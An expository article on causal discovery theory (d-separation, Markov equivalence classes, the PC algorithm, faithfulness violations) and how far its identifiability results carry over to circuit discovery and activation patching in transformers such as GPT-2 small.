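# Causal discovery theory and the identifiability of circuits in neural networks

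## Causal graphs, interventions and the wiring of a neural network

Causal discovery is a branch of statistics and computer science that uses observations and experiments to work out which variables in a system cause which others. Its central results are theorems about when such evidence leaves only one possible answer. Circuit discovery is a newer field within mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. Researchers use it to find the small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers in both fields disturb one part of a system, record what changes elsewhere, and draw their conclusions as graphs with arrows. Circuit researchers have adopted much of the vocabulary of causal discovery, but it is less clear whether the theorems also apply, because a trained network's wiring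 is already known and its computations are deterministic.

### Structural causal models and causal graphs

A structural causal model is a list of variables with one equation for each. The equation computes the variable's value from its direct causes, called its parents, and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, write this as V = f(parents of V, ε), where ε is the noise, and put no restriction on the form of f.

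An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) shows the parts. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days, without noticing it. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days each has probability 0.1. The model has three equations:

- K = noise (deficiency or not)
- B = f(K, noise) (banana or not)
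- M = g(K, noise) (migraine or not)

The equations determine the causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it. Here the graph is B ← K → M. The graph may not contain cycles, which are chains of arrows that lead from a variable back to itself. It omits the strength and form of each influence, which the equations specify.

An arrow from K to B means that changing K changes B for at least one setting of all the other variables, but not necessarily for every setting. Whether a cause is "direct" depends on which variables the model includes. If Cheryl's model included a variable for craving, the arrow from deficiency to banana might be replaced by one arrow from deficiency to craving and another from craving to banana.

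### Paths and d-separation

A path is a sequence of arrows joined end to end, regardless of which way each arrow points. Whether a path carries statistical dependence between its two ends depends on the variables in between, each of which fits one of three patterns.

In a chain, A → B → C, A and C are dependent, but conditioning on B (looking only at cases where B has a known value) removes the dependence. In the encyclopedia's gas grill example, the knob sets the gas level and the gas level sets the flame, so someone who already knows the gas level learns nothing more about the flame from the knob. A fork, A ← B → C, behaves the same way. Cheryl's deficiency causes both her banana eating and her migraines, so bananas predict migraines across her whole diary but not among the days with a deficiency.

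By contrast, in a collider, A → B ← C, conditioning on B, or on anything B causes, creates a dependence between A and C that was not there before. The grill lights only if the gas is on and someone presses the igniter, so gas level and igniter both have arrows into the flame. The two may be independent, but someone who sees no flame and knows that the gas is on can infer that nobody pressed the igniter.

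These rules combine into one criterion, called *d-separation*. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider where neither the middle variable nor any of its descendants is in Z. Z d-separates A and C if it blocks every path between them. When the noise terms are independent of one another, d-separation in the graph guarantees conditional independence in the data, but variables can be conditionally independent without being d-separated. Chains and forks also imply the same conditional independences, so independence tests cannot tell them apart, a problem called Markov equivalence.

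### Seeing a value and setting it

A hard intervention sets a variable to a fixed value and cuts it off from its usual causes. The experimenter replaces the variable's equation with a constant and removes every arrow into the variable from the graph. The standard notation for setting B to 1 is do(B = 1), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Cheryl's diary shows how much observing a variable can differ from setting it. She eats a banana on 26% of days (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), and she has the deficiency on about 69% of those. The probability of a migraine is therefore about 0.65 on days when she is seen to eat a banana, against 0.12 on days when she isn't. If a doctor instead makes her eat a banana whatever her state, the arrow from K to B is removed, the probability of deficiency returns to 20%, and the probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. It is also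 0.26 if the doctor forbids the banana, so none of the observed gap of more than fifty percentage points is a causal effect of eating bananas.

*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) contrasts gene knockout, which suppresses a gene's expression completely, with knockdown, a soft intervention that lowers expression but leaves the gene responsive to its regulators.

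All this reasoning assumes that replacing one equation leaves the others unchanged, a property called modularity or autonomy. The assumption can fail in medicine, for instance when patients report their symptoms differently because they know they are receiving a treatment. It holds by construction in a neural network, because overwriting one internal value does not change any weights.

### What "identifiable" means

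A causal graph or a causal effect is identifiable if the stated evidence, under the stated assumptions, is compatible with only one answer. Identifiability does not depend on the amount of data. Suppose Cheryl records only bananas and migraines. Her diary fits two models equally well: the true one, in which a hidden deficiency causes both, and one in which bananas cause migraines directly. If she were made to eat a banana, the probability of a migraine would be 0.26 under the first model and 0.65 under the second. Ten more years of diary entries would make the observed 0.65 more precise but would not help her choose between the models. Deciding by coin flip whether she eats a banana each day for a week would begin to distinguish them.

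Identifiability results therefore assume that the probabilities are known perfectly and describe what still can't be determined. Sometimes a quantity can only be narrowed to an interval. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, 11% of people exposed to asbestos develop lung cancer, against 6% of those not exposed. Ted was exposed and developed lung cancer. The probability that he would have stayed healthy without the exposure could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1, because the two percentages don't determine how many people would have fallen ill with or without exposure. Data on more patients would not narrow the range.

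Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the same idea to interpretability. Their equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that cannot be told apart using the available interactions with the model. Evidence can identify this class without showing which hypothesis in it is correct. On this account, a claim about a network's internals is incomplete without a list of the experiments behind it.

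### A transformer as a graph

The transformer is the architecture behind most current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. That running vector is the *residual stream*. Two kinds of component work on it. Attention heads copy information from one position to another, and MLP blocks (small networks of neurons) transform the information at a single position. Each component reads the stream, computes something, and adds its result back. Nothing overwrites the stream, so its content is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out as

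stream after layer ℓ = input embedding + sum over layers 1 to ℓ of (attention output + MLP output).

The attention output of a layer is itself the sum of what its heads contribute. This picture comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who also drew the consequence that matters most here. Since the stream only accumulates, a component can read what any component in any earlier layer wrote, however many layers lie between them. Multiplying the writer's output weights by the reader's input weights gives a "virtual weight" for the pair. (The sum is slightly idealised: before each reading the model rescales the stream, by an amount that depends on everything in it.)

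The computation graph has a node for each component and an edge wherever one component reads another's output. For a transformer, this graph is very dense. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. With the input embedding and the final output, that makes 158 nodes. They are joined by 11,611 edges, since every node connects to every later one, except that heads in the same layer run in parallel and do not connect to each other. Many of these edges may carry almost no information, because a head writes into a small subspace of the residual stream, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and a later head may read from a subspace that does not overlap with it.

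This graph is already a structural causal model, though an unusual one because it has no noise terms. The prompt determines every value in the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a computation graph as a deterministic causal model with an input variable, hidden variables, a function for each, and an ordering. The definition allows a trivial case in which a single hidden variable computes the whole network in one step. At the other extreme, every neuron could be a node. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explicitly treats the nodes and edges as fixed partly by the architecture and partly by the level of detail the user picks. The wiring is therefore known only once someone has decided what counts as a component.

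### Ablation, patching and two kinds of effect

GPT-2 small continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to find the components responsible. They measured the logit difference, which is the raw score the model gives to "Mary" minus the score it gives to "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

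The crudest experiment is ablation, which replaces a component's output with an uninformative value. This value can be zero, but that choice is arbitrary because later components may rely on the average output as a constant background, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. They instead used the component's mean output over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the useful information that one name occurs twice, since this is true of all of them. A third option is to use the component's output on another, randomly chosen input.

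Patching is more selective, and as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it, it takes three runs:

1. The clean run processes the original prompt and stores every component's output.
2. The corrupted run processes a prompt without the relevant clue, say "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to".
3. The patched run repeats one of the two, but with the output of one component taken from the other.

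The direction of the swap determines what the experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes "noising" from "denoising". Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the component was necessary, and denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether it was sufficient. The results can differ when, for example, two heads can each supply "Mary" on their own. Corrupting one head then has little effect, but patching the clean value into either one restores the answer.

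Ablation and patching are both hard interventions: the experimenter sets the component's output, and whatever the component read no longer matters. What remains is to decide how far the change may spread. Mazaheri and colleagues use a three-variable linear model that makes the arithmetic plain:

- X₂ = a·X₁ + noise
- X₃ = b·X₁ + c·X₂ + noise

Raising X₁ by one unit and letting all downstream variables respond changes X₃ by b + a·c, the total effect. Raising X₁ by one unit while holding X₂ fixed changes X₃ by b, the direct effect. With a = 3, b = 2 and c = −0.5, the direct effect is 2 and the total effect is 0.5.

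In a network, patching a head's output and recomputing all later layers measures the head's total effect. To measure the direct effect, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes only what one chosen later component receives from the head and keeps the other heads at their clean-run values. Statisticians call this the natural direct effect, the change in outcome when the cause changes but the intermediate variables keep the values they would have had without that change. Whether an effect counts as direct again depends on the choice of nodes. Wang and colleagues let the signal pass through MLP blocks and counted a path as direct if it avoided other attention heads.

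Path patching to the output identified a few heads in the last layers. Corrupting what three of them sent to the output made the logit difference drop sharply, and these heads were found to attend to "Mary" and copy the name. Corrupting two others made the logit difference rise, so those heads had been reducing the model's preference for the right answer. Another group affects the output indirectly, by steering the copying heads' attention away from "John", so to find it Wang and colleagues had to patch the paths into the copying heads and measure the effect on the output.

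### From a circuit to a causal graph

A circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph that is proposed to produce a given behaviour. To run a circuit on its own, researchers ablate everything outside it, so the function it computes depends partly on the ablation they choose. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary-and-John task has 26 of the 144 heads, in seven groups. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

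Researchers have noticed that circuit discovery resembles causal discovery. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, describes circuit discovery as selecting a causal subgraph edge by edge, keeping an edge if intervening on it lowers the chosen score. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to causal discovery algorithms that test possible edges for independence and keep those with strong dependence. It then fits linear structural equations with a residual term to a model's components, but presents them as a proxy for the network's nonlinear computation, not as a strict causal model. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious about what the usual evidence supports. In their classification, a successful ablation shows that the ablation affects behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the behaviour has a unique location.

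One theorem illustrates why the transfer needs checking case by case. Pearl proved in 1988 that observation alone determines the causal graph if four conditions hold, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists: a known order in which only earlier variables can cause later ones, no hidden common causes, a graph that accounts for the independences in the data without superfluous arrows, and a positive probability for every combination of values. A transformer can meet the first two conditions, because its layers supply the order and a researcher can record every activation. It fails the last because a head's output follows exactly from what the head reads, so almost all combinations of values never occur.

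Circuit researchers already have the network's full causal graph. They use interventions to infer the much sparser causal graph that matters for a single behaviour on a chosen set of prompts. Which theorems about inferring causal graphs apply to that task?

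## What observation alone leaves undecided: Markov equivalence classes

The classical theorems start from the weakest kind of evidence, a record of what each variable did while nobody interfered. Such a record shows which variables depend on one another but not which cause which, so inferring a causal graph from it requires an extra assumption.

### The causal Markov condition and the Verma–Pearl theorem

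That assumption is the causal Markov condition: given its parents, a variable is independent of every other variable that it does not influence, directly or indirectly. An example adapted from Geiger and Pearl (1988), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, has clouds causing rain, while rain and a broken pipe can each make a pavement wet:

Clouds → Rain → Wet pavement ← Broken pipe

Someone who knows whether it rained and whether the pipe broke learns nothing more about the pavement by looking at the sky. The condition is equivalent to the rule that d-separation in the graph guarantees independence in the data. It also splits the joint probability into one factor per variable:

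P(clouds) × P(rain | clouds) × P(pipe) × P(wet | rain, pipe)

For yes-or-no variables these factors take eight numbers to specify, while an arbitrary distribution over four such variables takes fifteen.

Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. A graph's Markov equivalence class is the set of all graphs equivalent to it. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) shows that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. Two variables are adjacent if an arrow joins them in either direction, and a collider A → B ← C is unshielded if A and C are not adjacent.

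Independences determine both features. No conditioning set separates two adjacent variables, while the parents of two non-adjacent variables, taken together, always separate them. For colliders, suppose A and C are both adjacent to B but not to each other. If B is a collider between them, conditioning on B creates a dependence, so no set that separates A from C contains B. If B is the middle of a chain or fork, every separating set contains it. Equivalent graphs therefore agree on both features. To prove the converse, Verma and Pearl showed by induction that if two graphs agree on both, every unblocked path in one has a counterpart in the other.

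The smallest interesting case has three variables. X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y have the same two adjacencies and no colliders, so they are equivalent. All three imply that X and Y are independent given Z, and nothing else. The first graph gives the joint probability as

P(x) · P(z | x) · P(y | z)

The first two factors multiply to P(x, z), and so do P(z) and P(x | z). Swapping one pair for the other gives

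P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | z)

which is the formula for the fork X ← Z → Y. One more swap gives the formula for X ← Z ← Y. Any distribution that one of these graphs can produce, the other two can produce as well. X → Z ← Y has the same adjacencies but an unshielded collider. It makes X and Y independent until someone conditions on Z, which is the opposite pattern.

Suppose Cheryl now records her potassium deficiency as well as her bananas and migraines. The data fit both the true graph, B ← K → M, and B → K → M, in which eating bananas causes the deficiency. If a doctor made her eat a banana, it would affect her migraines only if the second graph were true, so measuring the common cause has not settled whether bananas cause her migraines.

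### How large the classes are

Three labelled variables allow 25 causal graphs, which fall into 11 classes:

- The graph without arrows is a class of its own.
- The six graphs with one arrow form three classes of two.
- The twelve graphs with two arrows form six classes. For each choice of middle variable there is one class of three equivalent graphs and one class holding only the collider.
- The six graphs with three arrows form a single class, because every collider in them is shielded.

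In *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, Gillispie and Perlman (2001) used a computer to sort all graphs on up to ten variables into equivalence classes by the Verma–Pearl theorem. The graph totals below follow from their class counts and ratios.

| Variables | Causal graphs | Classes | Graphs per class | Classes with one member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 50% |
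| 3 | 25 | 11 | 2.3 | 36% |
| 4 | 543 | 185 | 2.9 | 32% |
| 5 | 29,281 | 8,782 | 3.3 | 30% |
| 10 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 | 28% |

By these figures, observation narrows more than four quintillion candidate graphs on ten variables to three or four on average. Schmid and Sly (2022) proved in *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* that, for a graph drawn uniformly at random, the expected size of its class stays below a fixed bound however many variables there are.

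But a graph drawn uniformly at random is almost always dense, and dense graphs contain many unshielded colliders. In *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) studied sparse random graphs, which are closer to what scientists expect of real systems. When each variable has only a few neighbours on average, class size grows almost exponentially with the number of variables.

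The proof uses an older lemma that reversing a single arrow V → W leaves a graph in its equivalence class exactly when W's parents are V and V's own parents. In the chain X → Z → Y, the first arrow passes this test and the second fails, because reversing the second would create a collider at Z. A sparse graph contains many pairs V → W in which V has no parents and W's only parent is V. If these pairs share no variables, each arrow can be reversed independently, so k pairs give at least 2ᵏ equivalent graphs, which is more than a million for twenty pairs.

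### From independences to a partially directed graph

Researchers usually draw a whole class as one partially directed graph, with an arrow wherever all members of the class agree on the direction and a plain line wherever they differ. The standard method for finding this graph is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who published it in 1991. The algorithm first finds the adjacencies and then the directions, as Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) describe in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*.

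Applied to the pavement example, with the true graph hidden from it, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. It joins all four variables to one another with plain lines, six in total.
2. It tests each pair without conditioning on anything. The broken pipe is independent of rain and of clouds, so it deletes those two lines. It also records the set that separated each pair, here the empty set.
3. It tests the remaining pairs again, conditioning on one neighbour at a time. Clouds and wet pavement are independent given rain, so it deletes that line and records {rain}. Three lines remain: clouds – rain, rain – pavement and pavement – pipe. No variable now has enough neighbours for a conditioning set of two, and the first phase ends.
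4. It looks at each pair of non-adjacent variables with a common neighbour. Rain and pipe share the pavement. The set that separated them did not contain the pavement, so the pavement must be a collider, and both lines become arrows into it. Clouds and wet pavement share rain, but rain was in their separating set and is therefore no collider.
5. It directs any remaining line for which one of the two directions would create a new unshielded collider or a cycle. Clouds – rain passes in both directions, since it yields a chain one way and a fork the other, so it stays a plain line.

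The result is

Clouds – Rain → Wet pavement ← Broken pipe

The Markov equivalence class for clouds and rain contains two causal graphs, one in which clouds cause rain and one in which rain causes clouds. No amount of observational weather data alone would rule out the second graph.

Suppose we replace clouds with a variable for whether someone slips, which depends on the wet pavement. Observation now determines every arrow. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* works through an example with this structure. Rain and the pipe again produce a collider at the pavement. The line between pavement and slipping must then point towards slipping, because the opposite arrow would create an unshielded collider between rain and slipping at the pavement, which the tests have already ruled out.

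Averin and colleagues list four assumptions that the algorithm depends on: the Markov condition holds; every independence in the data follows from the structure of the graph (causal faithfulness); no unmeasured variable causes two of the measured ones; and every statistical test gives the right answer. They consider the last the most fragile in practice. One wrong test result can also lead to other errors. If there are too few data on broken pipes for a test to detect the pipes' effect on the pavement, the algorithm deletes that line, never finds the collider, and leaves the direction between rain and pavement undecided as well.

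Stronger assumptions about the equations can remove the ambiguity. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (Eberhardt, 2008) points out that if every variable is a linear function of its causes plus non-Gaussian noise, observation alone is enough to distinguish even the three equivalent graphs on X, Y and Z.

### Layer order fixes the direction of every arrow

Nobody needs statistics to find out which way information flows between two components of a transformer, because the layers already supply an order.

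Epidemiologists may know that some variables belong to childhood and others to adulthood, which rules out arrows from the later group to the earlier. *Do we become wiser with time?* (Bang and Didelez, 2023) calls such groups tiers and shows that a tier ordering directs every adjacency between tiers. In one of its examples, independences alone direct two of seven adjacencies, and adding the tiers raises this to six. An adjacency within a tier can remain undirected.

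A transformer's components can be grouped into ordered tiers, with no edges between components in the same tier. GPT-2 small has 26 tiers: the input embedding, then two for each layer (the attention heads followed by the MLP block), then the output. All 11,611 edges of its computation graph run from an earlier tier to a later one, and they keep these directions in every circuit.

By the Verma–Pearl theorem, members of a Markov equivalence class share their adjacencies and differ only in the direction of some edges. If the order permits only one direction for each adjacency, then only one member of the class is compatible with it. This holds for sparse graphs, whose classes are very large without the order, and for a fully connected graph on n variables, whose class has n! members (one for each ordering).

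The argument applies to single components, but researchers often merge several heads into one node because the heads seem to do the same job. If one group contains heads from layers 3 and 9 and another has heads from layers 5 and 7, each group can influence the other, so the merged graph may have a cycle. Leaving components out can also hide common causes. In an analysis of attention heads alone, for example, an MLP block that feeds two later heads is an unmeasured common cause. Jahn and colleagues show that when a graph may include such hidden causes, equivalent graphs can differ even in their adjacencies.

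### Which arrows exist: the known-order result

Knowing the order of the variables does not by itself reveal which ones are adjacent. *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) makes this point about tiers, which forbid certain edge directions but have no bearing on whether two variables are adjacent. But when the order is known, there is a simple way to find the adjacencies from data.

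The construction that Geiger and Pearl describe takes the variables in order. For each variable, it finds a minimal set of earlier variables that makes the variable independent of the other earlier ones, then draws an arrow to it from each member of that set. The finished graph satisfies the Markov condition, and deleting any arrow would break it. A variable may have several such minimal sets, but if the distribution is strictly positive, meaning that every combination of values has a nonzero probability, each variable has only one and the graph is unique for that order. *Required sample size for learning sparse Bayesian networks with many variables* (Wocjan, Janzing and Beth, 2002) states the result in this form and credits it to Pearl. A transformer meets only some of the conditions of this 1988 theorem.

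The result is attractive because it assumes only that the true graph contains no superfluous arrows, not causal faithfulness. If two paths from one variable to another cancel exactly, the construction still finds both.

Positivity matters because it guarantees the intersection property. Under this property, if X is independent of A given B, and independent of B given A, then X is independent of A and B together. All three statements may also be conditional on further variables. Suppose X had two different minimal sets of parents, and let A be the parents found only in the first set and B those found only in the second. By the intersection property, only the parents shared by both sets would be needed, so neither set would be minimal.

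The rule can fail when some combinations of values never occur, and *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) notes that there are discrete counterexamples. In the simplest, three people, A, B and X, write down the result of the same coin flip. Given B's note, A's note adds no information about X's, and the same holds with A and B swapped. Yet X's note depends on the other two. If X copied one of them, we could not tell from the notes which one.

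Noise does not necessarily help. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) gives an example in which A lies either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. B is A plus noise of at most 0.3, so it always has the same sign as A. X is about 10 when B is positive and about 0 when B is negative, with a little noise of its own. X depends only on the sign, which can be read equally well from A or B. The order A, B, X therefore allows two minimal graphs, A → B → X and X ← A → B. Peters knew of no method that could recover the right one from observation. Peters also shows that the rule can hold without strict positivity. For continuous variables, for example, it is enough that the possible combinations of values form one connected region.

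Activations are far from meeting either condition. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 prompts through GPT-2 small and records all 158 nodes. If every node takes a different value on each prompt, the recorded values could be combined in 1,000¹⁵⁸ ways, but only 1,000 of those combinations occur. Head A's output on one prompt appears alongside head B's output on another only if someone patches it in.

The construction can therefore return many different graphs, even when the order of the components is known. Suppose a network has an input embedding and nine components that run one after another, each reading everything before it, and that no component gives the same output for two different prompts in the sample. Any one earlier value then identifies the prompt and so determines every later value, which makes every single predecessor of a component a minimal set of parents. The first component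 has one possible parent, the second has two, and the ninth has nine, so there are 9! = 362,880 minimal graphs. All of them respect the known order and satisfy the Markov condition, but each has only nine edges, so none is the network's actual wiring, which has 45.

Verma and Pearl excluded deterministic variables from their theorem. Geiger and Pearl gave a stronger version of d-separation for them, in which a path is also blocked if the conditioning set determines the value of any variable along it. In a neural network, the input embedding determines the value of every later component, so conditioning on it separates every pair of them, even when one takes the other's output directly as input. This is one reason independence tests reveal so little about how the network's components are connected.

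Adding a small amount of independent Gaussian noise to every component's output would make the distribution strictly positive, so the known-order result would apply. But adding noise is an intervention, and the recovered graph would be the wrong one for circuit research. Later components respond at least slightly to nearly everything they read, so the recovered graph would be close to the full computation graph.

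In classical causal discovery, under the assumptions of the PC algorithm, observational data determine which variables are adjacent but not the direction of every edge. A transformer's architecture fixes the direction of every edge, so that ambiguity disappears, but recorded activations don't determine which of the 11,611 edges a given behaviour depends on.

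## The causal faithfulness assumption and how it fails

The PC algorithm deletes the line between two variables as soon as one test finds them independent. In the pavement example this was correct, because clouds wet the pavement only through rain. But one variable can cause another directly and still be independent of it, and the algorithm then deletes an arrow that belongs in the graph. The causal faithfulness assumption rules out such cases.

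### What the assumption adds to the Markov condition

Under the causal Markov condition, d-separation in the graph guarantees independence in the data. Causal faithfulness is the converse assumption that if two variables are independent given some (possibly empty) set, then that set d-separates them in the graph.

Without faithfulness, independences reveal almost nothing about the graph. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables contains no d-separations, so it satisfies the Markov condition whatever the data look like. Dependences are still informative. Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, point out that if X and Y are dependent, the Markov condition implies that one causes the other or a third variable causes both.

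The known-order result needs only minimality, the weaker assumption that the true graph has no superfluous arrows. When the order is unknown, minimality helps little, because each ordering of the variables has its own minimal graph and these graphs usually have little in common. Causal faithfulness narrows the candidates to a single Markov equivalence class.

### Two paths that cancel

Here is a linear model in which the assumption fails. The noise terms are independent and Gaussian, each with variance 1.

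- X₁ = noise
- X₂ = 2·X₁ + noise
- X₃ = −2·X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₁ affects X₃ along two paths. The direct arrow contributes −2, and the path through X₂ contributes 2 × 1 = 2. If we substitute the equation for X₂ into the one for X₃, the X₁ terms drop out, and X₃ is just the sum of two noise terms. X₁ and X₃ are therefore independent, although an arrow joins them. The correlations are:

| Pair | Correlation | Correlation given the third variable |
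|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| X₂ and X₃ | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| X₁ and X₃ | 0 | −0.67 |

The PC algorithm finds zero correlation between X₁ and X₃ and deletes the line between them. Because the set that separated them did not contain X₂, the algorithm makes X₂ a collider and returns X₁ → X₂ ← X₃. This graph lacks one of the true graph's arrows and reverses another, but it can produce exactly the same joint distribution. For example, let X₃ be independent noise with variance 2, and let X₂ = 2·X₁ + 0.5·X₃ + noise with variance 0.5. More observations would therefore not correct the error.

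An experiment on X₂ would expose the error, because raising X₂ by one unit raises X₃ by one unit in the true system and does nothing in the wrong one. But an experiment on X₁ alone would not reveal the missing arrow. Raising X₁ by one unit raises X₂ by two, and the two contributions to X₃ again cancel, so the total effect on X₃ is zero. If the experimenter also holds X₂ fixed, X₃ falls by 2, which is the direct effect of X₁. In a neural network, patching a component and recomputing all later layers would miss this connection, while path patching along the direct edge would find it. By using experiments that hold other variables fixed, Mazaheri and colleagues replace causal faithfulness with a weaker assumption that allows cancellation.

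Knowing the order of the variables also solves the problem. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) note in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* that a researcher who knows the order tests X₁ and X₃ only while conditioning on X₂, and the correlation of −0.67 reveals the arrow. A transformer's layers supply an order, so cancellation alone would not make an observational analysis of a noisy transformer fail. It would still mislead someone who patches one component at a time and looks only at total effects.

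### Birth-control pills and the detection of violations

The philosopher Germund Hesslow published the best-known example of cancellation in 1976. Birth-control pills raise the risk of thrombosis by increasing a chemical in the blood that promotes clotting. They also lower the risk by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects balanced exactly, women who take the pill would have thrombosis as often as women who don't.

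Whether a researcher could notice the problem depends on what the researcher measured. Zhang and Spirtes call a violation detectable if the independences in the data match no causal graph at all. Suppose the study records only pills, pregnancy and thrombosis. As Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, spell out, the data then match this graph:

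Pill → Pregnancy ← Thrombosis

Medical knowledge makes it implausible that thrombosis causes or prevents pregnancy in this way, but the independences don't rule it out, so the violation can't be detected from them.

If the study also measures the blood chemical, the pill no longer has a direct arrow to thrombosis, since both of its influences pass through measured variables. Two sets now separate the pill from thrombosis: the empty set, because of the cancellation, and the set containing the chemical and pregnancy, because of the Markov condition. Pregnancy is only in the second set, but the rule for colliders requires it to be in all separating sets or in none. No graph fits, so a careful researcher would know that something was wrong.

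Zhang and Spirtes prove a general version. Given the Markov condition and minimality, a violation can be undetectable only if the true graph contains a triangle (three variables that are all joined to one another) and the paths around it cancel. They find this somewhat reassuring because sparse graphs contain few triangles. That reassurance doesn't extend to a transformer's computation graph, where any three components from different tiers form a triangle.

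Causal faithfulness can also fail without cancelling paths. In one of their examples, a dog bites the right hand of a terrorist who is about to press a detonator, and the terrorist presses it with the left hand instead. The bite affects which hand presses the detonator, and pressing it causes the explosion, but the explosion happens whether or not the dog bites. In another, a bell rings with probability 0.2 if two fair coins match and 0.8 if they differ. Whatever the first coin shows, the probability of hearing the bell is 0.5, and the same holds for the second coin, so the bell is independent of each coin on its own. Both violations are detectable. For cases like the bell, Marx and colleagues propose testing a variable against two others jointly. This test finds the dependence, but with only these three variables it does not show which one is the effect of the other two.

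An algorithm can treat a detectable violation of causal faithfulness as a warning. Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2006), in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, split the assumption into a part about which variables are adjacent and a part about colliders, and showed that the second is testable if the first holds. Their conservative version of the PC algorithm looks for further separating sets before it directs any arrows into a possible collider. If only some of the sets contain that variable, it leaves the directions open. Zhang and Spirtes report that, in simulations where causal faithfulness held, it ran almost as fast as the original and made significantly fewer mistakes. The extra check also guards against errors in limited samples, where a weak dependence is hard to distinguish from independence.

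### How rare violations are

The usual defence of causal faithfulness is that exact cancellation is extremely unlikely. In the three-variable model, it requires the direct coefficient to equal minus the product of the other two. If we plot every choice of the three coefficients as a point in space, the choices that cancel form a surface, which has zero volume.

Meek (1995), in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*, proved this for all causal graphs over variables with finitely many values. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had already proved it for linear models with Gaussian noise. The argument has three steps:

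1. An independence that the graph does not imply holds only if the parameters satisfy a particular polynomial equation.
2. Some parameter values fail the equation, so its solutions have measure zero, meaning that they take up none of the volume of parameter space.
3. A graph has finitely many such independences, so all the violations together still have measure zero.

Parameters drawn from a smooth probability distribution therefore produce a violation with probability zero. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, extended the idea to models of any functional form. A collection this large has no standard notion of volume, so they used a topological notion of size. They showed that an arbitrarily small change can remove any violation, and that a distribution without violations stays free of them under sufficiently small changes.

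Meek thought near violations were the harder problem. Suppose the direct coefficient in the example is −1.99 instead of −2. Causal faithfulness now holds, but the correlation between X₁ and X₃ is only about 0.007. A researcher would need roughly 80,000 observations for that correlation to be twice its standard error. With fewer, the PC algorithm will usually make the same mistake as before. A large enough sample exists for any system that satisfies causal faithfulness, but the size required depends on the system and has no upper bound.

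Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, introduced a stricter assumption called strong causal faithfulness. It requires that whenever a set of variables fails to d-separate two others, the partial correlation of those two given the set is larger than a threshold λ in absolute value. For a fixed number of variables, λ can shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so λ = 0.01 corresponds very roughly to 10,000 observations and λ = 0.001 to a million.

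Violations of the stricter assumption do have volume. Each cancelling surface becomes a slab, with a thickness that depends on λ, and Uhler and colleagues worked out how much of the space the slabs fill. They assumed linear models with unit noise and with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Even the fully connected graph on three variables has six surfaces, one for each pair with and without conditioning on the third variable. Larger graphs have many more, and the surfaces also curve more, so they take up more of the space. For some shapes of graph, Uhler and colleagues derived lower bounds on the share of models that violate strong causal faithfulness. With ten variables, their formulas give:

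| Shape of the graph | Lower bound | Value at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree (one path between any two variables) | 1 − (1 − λ)⁹ | 9% |
| Ring (a single loop, ignoring arrow directions) | 1 − (1 − λ)⁴⁶ | 37% |
| Eight parallel paths from one variable to another | 1 − (1 − λ)¹⁰³² | over 99.99% |

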